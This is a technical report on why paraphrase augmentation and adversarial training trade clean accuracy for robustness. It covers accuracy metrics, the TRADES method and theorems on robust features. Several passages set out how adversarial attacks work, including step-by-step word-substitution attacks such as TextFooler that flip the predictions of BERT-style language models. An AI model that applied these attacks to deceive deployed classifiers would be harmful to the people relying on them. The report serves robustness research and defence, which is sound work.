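# The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in paraphrase augmentation and adversarial training

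## How clean and robust accuracy are measured, and how the two kinds of training work

Paraphrase augmentation and adversarial training are two ways of making a machine-learning model less sensitive to small changes in its input. A model may answer "At what temperature does water boil?" correctly but get "What is water's boiling point?" wrong, even though the two questions mean the same thing. Paraphrase augmentation adds generated rewordings of the training inputs to the training set, each with the label (the correct answer) of the original input. During adversarial training, an algorithm searches for modified inputs that raise the model's loss (the error score that training reduces), and the model then trains on those inputs.

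Both methods usually improve accuracy on modified inputs but often lower it slightly on ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the trade-off to the data, because some patterns that help on ordinary inputs lead to errors on modified ones, so no model could be best at both, even with unlimited examples. Others think that a model that is good at both exists, but that the usual training methods don't find it because they have too few examples. Some researchers blame the generated examples, since a rewording can change a text's meaning but keep the old label. Others find that the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on the kind of perturbation, in particular on whether training alters the words of a text or the vectors that represent those words inside the model.

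### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. A training method's drop in clean accuracy is measured in percentage points, compared with the same model trained normally. If normal training gives 92% and adversarial training gives 90.5%, the drop is 1.5 points.

For modified inputs there are two quite different figures. Both start from a perturbation set, meaning all the modified versions of an input that should keep its correct label. Perturbed accuracy counts the modified inputs one by one and gives the share that the model gets right. Robust accuracy counts test inputs, and an input scores only if the model gets it right under every allowed modification (or, in practice, under the worst one that an attack finds). An invented example shows how far apart they can be:

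| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Right on every version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| How many sides does a hexagon have? | right | right | right | right | yes |

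Clean accuracy here is 4 out of 4, or 100%. Perturbed accuracy is 9 out of 12, or 75%. Robust accuracy is 1 out of 4, or 25%. If all three errors had fallen on the question about Australia, perturbed accuracy would still be 75%, but robust accuracy would rise to 75%. Comparing average scores between paraphrase columns would hide the problem, because each column scores 75%.

Robust accuracy also depends on how many modifications the set contains, so a robust accuracy figure means little without a description of the set. For example, if a model answers 90% of paraphrases correctly and its errors are independent, it will answer all of ten paraphrases of the same question correctly only about 35% of the time.

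Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the two quantities as errors. The standard error is the expected loss on unmodified inputs:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The robust error is the expected maximum loss over the perturbation set $T(x)$:

$$L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

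Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, clean accuracy is $1-L_{\text{std}}$ and robust accuracy is $1-L_{\text{rob}}$. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy as long as $T(x)$ includes the unmodified input. The definition also requires that modifying the input not change the distribution of correct labels, so $P(y\mid x')=P(y\mid x)$ for every $x'$ in $T(x)$. A tiny change to an image nearly always meets this condition, but for a reworded sentence it is an assumption.

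These terms are not standard. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines "robust accuracy" as average accuracy on changed data, which this report calls perturbed accuracy. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences for text models, reports "accuracy under attack", which is robust accuracy as estimated by a particular attack. This estimate is an upper bound because the attack may miss changes that would make the model fail.

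Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack makes wrong. This measure can make a weak model look robust. If a model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and an attack makes 60 of those predictions wrong, the success rate is 67% and 30 predictions remain correct. If a weaker model gets 50 right and loses 25, the success rate is lower, at 50%, even though only 25 predictions remain correct. Wang and Lin left generative language models out of their benchmark for roughly this reason. In their preliminary tests, these models had lower clean accuracy than smaller classifiers, so a low attack success rate would have misled readers.

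### Making paraphrases and adding them to training

Back-translation is the oldest of the common ways to generate paraphrases. One system translates a sentence into another language and a second translates it back, which changes some of the wording. Yoo and Qi (2021) used back-translation from English to German and back as a baseline for their method in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*.

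Unlike back-translation, a syntax-controlled generator gives control over what changes. It takes a sentence and a target structure, and might turn "If it rains, we will cancel the match" into "We will cancel the match if it rains". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes 2018 work by Iyyer and co-authors that fooled text classifiers by restructuring sentences in this way.

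More recent work mostly prompts a large language model to rewrite the input. The benchmark *RoParQ* (2025), for instance, consists of questions from established tests such as MMLU and CommonsenseQA with paraphrases from proprietary models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) goes beyond prompting and trains the paraphrase generator, partly to attack a question-answering model. In the second stage of training, the reward depends on whether a model that answered the original question correctly gives a factually wrong answer to the paraphrase, as judged by another language model.

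Once the paraphrases exist, adding them to training is simple. With $N$ training inputs and $k$ paraphrases $x_{i1},\dots,x_{ik}$ of each, the model minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell(f_\theta(x_{ij}),y_i)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the paraphrases count. At $\alpha=0$ this is normal training, and at $\alpha=1$ originals and paraphrases count equally. Researchers can set the weight without noticing. For example, adding three paraphrases of each input to the training set amounts to $\alpha=3$, so three quarters of the loss comes from generated text.

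### Adversarial training, step by step

Paraphrase augmentation fixes its extra examples in advance. Adversarial training keeps choosing new ones, because the inputs that fool a model change as the model learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation for images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

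This objective minimises the robust error from above. The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$, within an allowed region $\mathcal{S}$, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss under that change. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ typically allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

The usual algorithm for the inner search is projected gradient descent. (The name is slightly off, since the search climbs the loss.) It starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeats

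$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The algorithm moves every pixel by a fixed step $\eta$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has left the region. With a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, a pixel already shifted by 0.025 would have its shift increased to 0.035, and the projection would reduce it to 0.03. After a few rounds, the algorithm updates the parameters once on the perturbed image, as in ordinary training, and starts a new search for the next batch. With five search steps, the default in Wang and Lin's benchmark, each update takes roughly six times as much computation as a normal one.

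Nothing guarantees that such a search finds the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best networks reached more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

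Text does not fit this scheme directly, because there is no word 0.01 away from "robust". One way round the problem is to perturb the word vectors. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a small random change $\delta$ to the vectors.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, take a step along it, and clip the result to within $\pm\varepsilon$.
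3. Repeat the second step a set number of times.
4. Update the model on the sum of the clean loss and the perturbed loss.

It is fast. The drawback is that the perturbed vectors need not correspond to any real text.

The other route is to search over actual words, and here the numbers explode. A text of $N$ words with $M$ possible replacements each has $(M+1)^N-1$ modified versions, which for 20 words and 5 synonyms apiece is about 3.7 quadrillion. Attackers therefore search greedily. The best-known word-substitution attack is TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores:

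1. Delete each word in turn, record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls, and rank the words by that fall. Ignore function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms by the similarity of their word vectors. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence and discard any that moves the sentence's overall meaning too far, as scored by a separate sentence-comparison model.
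4. If some candidate flips the prediction, pick the flipping candidate closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

In one example, the attack changed the classifier's prediction for a film review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". On IMDB film reviews, it cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% while replacing about 6% of the words. The attack needed over a thousand queries to the model per review.

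That makes it too slow to run at every training step. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, ranks words with a single gradient computation instead of one deletion per word, and uses a smaller model to compare meanings. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. They trained for one normal pass over the data and then three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, they attacked the current model until they had new examples amounting to 20% of the training set, and added these with their original labels. Their objective has the same form as the augmentation formula above, with $\alpha=1$, but the extra examples come from attacks on the current model.

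*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) compared training methods on IMDB reviews under adversarially chosen word substitutions. Accuracy was 8% with normal training, 35% with data augmentation and 75% with the paper's own method. That method calculates an upper bound on the loss that any combination of substitutions could cause and trains the model to lower that bound, without searching for damaging combinations. Augmentation helped, but a handful of samples cannot cover a set of combinations that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

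### The consistency loss

Labelled paraphrases make a model's answers stable only indirectly. A consistency loss targets stability itself, by penalising different outputs for an input and its modified version:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_{ij})\big)$$

$D$ measures the distance between two outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The label $y_i$ appears only in the first term, so the second term also works on unlabelled text and does not penalise two identical wrong answers.

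In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) wanted a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to give the same answer when a doctor rephrased the question. When they trained it with the consistency term alone, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. They then added a term for the correct answer on both phrasings. With both terms, the share of paraphrase pairs with conflicting answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4%.

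Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the consistency loss with simply adding labelled variants, in linear regression where the variants keep their labels. Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $d_{\text{aug}}$ the number along which the variants differ from the originals, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels. The expected excess error is

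$$\frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}\ \text{ with consistency,}\qquad \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}\ \text{ with added labelled variants,}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the augmentation. With 30 dimensions, 50 training examples, unit noise and variants that differ along 25 dimensions, consistency gives an error of 0.1, and added variants give something between 0.1 and 0.6. Forcing equal outputs removes those 25 dimensions from the problem and leaves 5 to estimate, while the other method still has to learn in all 30. Their experiments on image classification pointed the same way. Language models are a long way from linear regression, of course, so this is a reason to expect an advantage on text and no more than that.

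Some procedures combine these methods. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method, Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning, that trains on the labels of both the clean and the reworded input and adds a consistency term between the two outputs. One of the two procedures that Altinisik and colleagues compare searches adversarially for the change to the word vectors that moves the output furthest from the clean output, then penalises the gap between the two outputs.

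### Reading the results

Researchers often collect the modified inputs that fooled one model and reuse them as a fixed test set. Almost any other model scores well on such a set. Jin and colleagues took the modified IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool BERT and gave them to two older, undefended networks, which scored 84.1% and 85.1%. When TextFooler attacked those networks directly, they scored 0.0% and 0.3%.

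Testing a retrained model on old adversarial examples also overstates its robustness. After Yoo and Qi's adversarial training, BERT scored 93.96% on TextFooler examples that had fooled the old BERT, but a new TextFooler attack still succeeded 66.0% of the time, down from 85.0% before training. That improvement is much smaller than the first figure suggests. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the model whose errors make up a test set scores zero on it by construction, so absolute scores on that set are meaningless. Rankings can also be unreliable. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered test sets with 18 different models and found that the order of the evaluated models could depend heavily on which model was used for filtering. Running a new attack on each model gives a safer comparison.

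Robustness to one attack also may not carry over to another. Yoo and Qi trained models with A2T and with a variant, A2T-MLM, which takes its replacement words from a language model's predictions for a hidden word. They tested the models against four attacks not used in training. The attack success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons, though often by only a percentage point or two. The exceptions can be large. On Yelp reviews, training BERT with A2T-MLM cut A2T-MLM's own success rate from 47.1% to 27.9% but raised TextFooler's from 55.9% to 67.7%.

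Noise also affects these measurements, especially the drop in clean accuracy, which is usually small. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiment, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3% on 158 questions, a difference of three answers. Larger test sets fix that problem, but results also vary between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a different random seed gives a different model. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds per task. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on one large paraphrase-detection dataset (QQP), 0.93 on a smaller one (MRPC), and 18.22 on a small inference task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a language model three times to reason in Greek,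 changing only the seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

They also give a formula in which each method needs about $2\,(3.24\,s/\Delta)^2$ runs to detect a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with 90% power, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. To detect a one-point difference, each method needs one run with the spread on QQP and about 19 with the spread on MRPC. Yoo and Qi did three runs per model. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 count by Steven Bethard in which 24 of 85 language-processing papers used a single fixed seed.

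## The view that robustness and clean accuracy conflict in the data

Standard training rewards a model for using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a small change to the input can destroy. If such a pattern carries information about the label that nothing else in the input carries, a robust model cannot use it, so its clean accuracy falls. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a data distribution they constructed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

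### A distribution in which no classifier does well on both

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d+1$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of the $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred a small distance $\eta$ on the label's side of zero. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt{d}=0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

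The average of all the weak features still has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d}=0.01$, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

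| Classifier ($p=0.95$) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Statistically best use of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer classifier might be expected to get 99% on both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

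whenever the attacker can move each feature by $2\eta$ or more. The proof is short. On clean inputs the weak features come from the correct label's distribution, and after the attack they come from exactly the wrong label's distribution. The strong feature stays as it was. So the strong and weak features point to different labels on a fraction $1-p$ of clean inputs but on a fraction $p$ of attacked ones, and nothing in an input reveals whether somebody has attacked it.

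Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak features when the strong feature agrees with them, and $b$ the same probability when it disagrees. Answering against the weak features is an error on clean inputs and correct on attacked ones, so

$$\text{clean error}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}=(1-p)\,a+p\,b.$$

Because $p\ge\tfrac12$, each term on the right is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the matching term on the left, and the bound follows.

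A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies only 1% of clean inputs. The strong and weak features disagree on 5% of clean inputs, so the classifier can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the features disagree on 95% of inputs, so the classifier's accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. This limit rises to 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature attains.

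When the model is linear, adversarial training finds that last classifier. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ on average to the score of the correct label, but an attacker can subtract $2\eta$, so training drives the weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a standard linear method, the support vector machine, with slightly stronger weak features ($\eta\ge4/\sqrt{d}$). Normal training of the same model gave over 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack. Both results assume that the learner minimises the loss over the whole distribution, as if it had unlimited data.

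They also looked for the same behaviour in images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% with normal training. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% with pixel changes limited to 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Training on half clean and half attacked images at the largest limit raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

The effect of dataset size is stronger evidence for this view. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, particularly on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the number of images grew and eventually became a loss. This makes it harder to attribute the loss to scarce data, although the full datasets are finite too.

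Tsipras and colleagues examined a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens, in which each pixel has a single weight. Normal training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained normally on only the most strongly correlated pixels, they got a robust classifier without using attacks in training. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This shows the theorem's mechanism on real data, though on a very simple task.

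### Robust and non-robust features, in images and in text

In 2019, Ilyas and co-authors turned the distinction between strong and weak features into general definitions, which Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, set out in their lecture notes. A feature is any function $f$ that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

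$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. In the distribution above, the strong feature's correlation with the label is 0.90 and falls to 0.84 under attack. The scaled average of the weak features has a higher correlation, 0.95, but it falls to −0.95 under attack.

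Cagnetta and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ilyas and co-authors modified an image dataset so that only robust features remained. Normal training on the modified images was enough to produce a robust classifier, so a model's fragility depends on the data as well as the training procedure.

In text, a weak feature could be a choice between near-synonyms. Suppose people who liked a film write "film" slightly more often, and people who disliked it write "movie" slightly more often. No reader would rely on this choice, but it carries a little information about the writer's opinion. If a long review contains 100 such choices, each matching the opinion 60% of the time and independently of the rest, a majority vote over them is right about 97% of the time. A typical review of this kind has 60 matching choices, so an attacker who swaps 11 of them for synonyms reverses the vote. A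 sentence such as "I want my money back" is a strong feature. Swapping synonyms hardly affects it, but it is sometimes wrong because of irony or mixed feelings.

Real word choices are not independent, so the 97% is too high. But the example suggests how the two kinds of training should differ if this view is right. Adversarial training reverses such cues, as in the theorem. A paraphrase generator that picks between the two words at random only removes their correlation with the label, so each choice matches the label 50% of the time in the paraphrases, compared with 60% in the originals and 55% in an equal mixture. A model that cannot tell paraphrases from originals will then give these cues less weight, relative to plain statements of opinion, than is best for ordinary reviews. Paraphrase augmentation should therefore reduce clean accuracy, but by less than adversarial training does.

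### Splitting the robust error: TRADES

If there is a conflict, a sensible training method should let its user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed one around an exact split of the robust error:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unmodified inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary. In the earlier table of four questions, the natural error is 0, the boundary error is 75%, and the robust error is 75%.

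Their example of the conflict divides the line from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels, and lets the attacker move a point by up to $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every point is within reach of a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

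The split holds for any classifier on any data, so it is no evidence of a conflict by itself. A model with wide margins and no mistakes would make both terms zero. Its practical value is that training can address the two terms separately. Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both terms with a smooth upper bound. The resulting method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in T(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

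The TRADES paper writes the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$. The term that $\beta$ multiplies is a consistency loss with an adversarially chosen $x'$. Standard adversarial training compares the model's output on $x'$ with the label, whereas TRADES compares it with the model's output on the clean input $x$. The search for $x'$ has to start from a slightly randomised copy of $x$, because at $x$ the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

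Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network at ten settings of the weight. These are six of them:

| Weight $\beta$ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Digits clean | Digits robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
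| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the first step, from 0.1 to 0.2, lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.2. The step from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0. On the digits, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the digits being an easier task. In the theorem's terms, the robust features of a digit may be almost enough to identify it, which would put $p$ close to 1.

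The CIFAR-10 columns show what one method achieved with one network and 50,000 images, not the limit that the data impose. On a larger network, TRADES with $\beta=1$ reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, against 87.3% and 47.0% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES did better on both measures with the same data, so the data cannot account for all the accuracy that the older method lost. Normal training of the larger network gave 95.3% clean accuracy, 6.7 points more than TRADES, and that gap could still be due to the data, the method or both.

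*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out a known flaw in TRADES, whose consistency term pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong. MART, which came after TRADES, treats misclassified inputs separately for this reason.

### Linear transformers lose clean accuracy even with unlimited data

Tsipras and colleagues used a rather contrived distribution, with a single strong feature and thousands of identical weak ones. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proved that clean accuracy also drops under much milder conditions.

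The models are transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a simplified (linear) form of attention. They learn in context, which means that each input contains labelled examples of a new task followed by a query, and the model classifies the query without changing its parameters. The two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite means and the same spread, rotated at random for each task. During adversarial training, an attacker moves the query by a limited distance but does not change the labelled examples.

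Kumano let both the number of training tasks and the number of examples per task go to infinity, and compared the adversarially trained model's clean error with the lowest that any classifier could achieve:

$$\text{excess clean error}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \varepsilon=0 \text{ or } r=1\\ C>0 & \text{if } \varepsilon>0 \text{ and } r\ge2\end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the attack, and $r$ is the number of distinct eigenvalues of the covariance matrix whose eigenspaces contain part of the class mean. In other words, if we take axes along which the noise is uncorrelated and keep only those where the two classes have different means, $r$ is the number of different noise levels among them.

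Let $\mu_i$ be the class mean along axis $i$ and $v_i$ the variance of the noise along it. The best classifier for clean inputs gives axis $i$ the weight $\mu_i/v_i$. The best robust classifier gives it $\mu_i/(v_i+\tau)$, where $\tau$ grows with the size of the attack. If all the variances are equal, adding $\tau$ shrinks every weight by the same factor and no prediction changes. If the variances differ, the axes with the least noise lose the largest share of their weight, so predictions can change.

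In an example with two axes, both with mean 1 and with variances of 1 and 0.25, the weights that maximize clean accuracy are 1 and 4. They give 98.7% clean accuracy and 69.0% accuracy against an attacker who can move the query by 0.94. For that attack $\tau=1$, so the weights that maximize accuracy under attack are 0.5 and 0.8. They give 97.9% clean accuracy and 73.9% under attack.

So $r\ge2$ requires only that the informative directions in the data differ in how noisy they are, which must be true of almost any real dataset. This theorem holds for any attack size above zero, up to the point where the attacker could cancel the class mean entirely, whereas the earlier theorem needs an attacker strong enough to reverse a feature. However, this theorem does not give the size of $C$, which is less than one percentage point in the two-axis example.

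Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks, five times each. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but the standard deviation between runs was nearly four points, so that difference could be due to chance. Because these training sets are finite, even the clear drop on Tiny ImageNet could have a cause other than the one in the theorem.

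### Does language have this structure?

These theorems all prove that there exist distributions in which robustness and clean accuracy conflict. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states the result this way ("There are distributions where…") and lists as an open question whether robust training can avoid losing useful non-robust features. Nobody has shown that text has such a distribution. It would have to meet at least two conditions.

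One is that the fragile cues add something that the stable ones lack. The cap of $\delta p/(1-p)$ is very sensitive to how reliable the stable feature is. With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. With $p=0.99$, the cap is 99% and the conflict almost disappears. A better stable feature can therefore remove the problem without changing the task. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for road signs. A sticker may make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, but a laser scan showing that the sign is octagonal rules out that answer. The paper proves that enforcing such known constraints changes the result of Tsipras and colleagues, and it reports gains in both robustness and accuracy on recognising road signs and identifying speakers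 by voice.

The other, less obvious condition concerns whether an allowed change alters the probabilities of the labels. Raghunathan and colleagues' definition of robust error requires that it does not. If that held exactly, the most accurate classifier would give the same answer to every version of an input, and robustness would not reduce accuracy. All three constructions break the requirement. In the stripes, the attacker moves a point into a region with the other label. In Kumano's clouds, a step towards the other class makes that class more likely. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, a typical attacked input with $p=0.95$ favours the wrong label by odds of about 3.5 million to one, so a classifier that gets it "wrong" has chosen the more probable label.

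The constructions are still relevant. An attacker who changes "film" to "movie" throughout a review has not changed the reviewer's opinion, even if the word counts now suggest a different one, and a user would still want the original answer. But a conflict can arise only when the meaning of the text leaves the label partly uncertain, so that incidental wording helps predict it. This happens when predicting a reviewer's star rating, because two people can write much the same review and give different ratings. In contrast, the meaning of a question about the capital of Australia settles the answer, so $p$ is 1 for a model that interprets the question correctly, and the theorem then puts no limit on robust accuracy. If paraphrase training makes a model worse at such questions, the cause has to be something other than a conflict in the data. People are both accurate and robust on many such tasks,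 which also suggests that the data contain no conflict.

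## The view that limited data and the training method cause the cost

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the allowed changes are too small to matter to a person, because human readers are both. If they are right, clean accuracy drops because training fails to find such a classifier.

There are two main proposals for why training fails to produce a model that is both accurate and robust. One is that many possible models fit a limited set of examples, and the training method produces a poor one. The other is that the models are too simple to be both.

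### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replaced the human reader with a condition that anyone can check. They call data $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. For such data, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\;\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

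Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of all possible inputs with label $i$, so the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the answer stays correct.

They then measured the separation in four image datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

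| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The theorem requires a distance of more than twice the attack size, which all four datasets have once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are excluded. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

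I think that conclusion is too strong for these measurements.

The theorem covers all possible inputs, but the measurements cover only a finite sample, which can be well separated even when the underlying distribution is not. For example, no classifier achieves both high clean accuracy and high robustness on Tsipras and colleagues' distribution. Yet with 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 points sampled from it will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over 60 times the attack size of 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the separation test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between samples and distributions, but reply that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. Their measurements do rule out the simplest kind of conflict, in which nearly identical images have different labels.

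The proof also gives no training method. Constructing the classifier $g$ requires knowing every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only some of them.

### Correctly labelled examples can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues showed how a shortage of examples can produce the trade-off even when the data contain no conflict. Their example is a noiseless linear regression with three features that predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$. The true weights are $(1,0,c)$, and the training set contains a single input, $(0,0,1)$, with the correct answer $c$.

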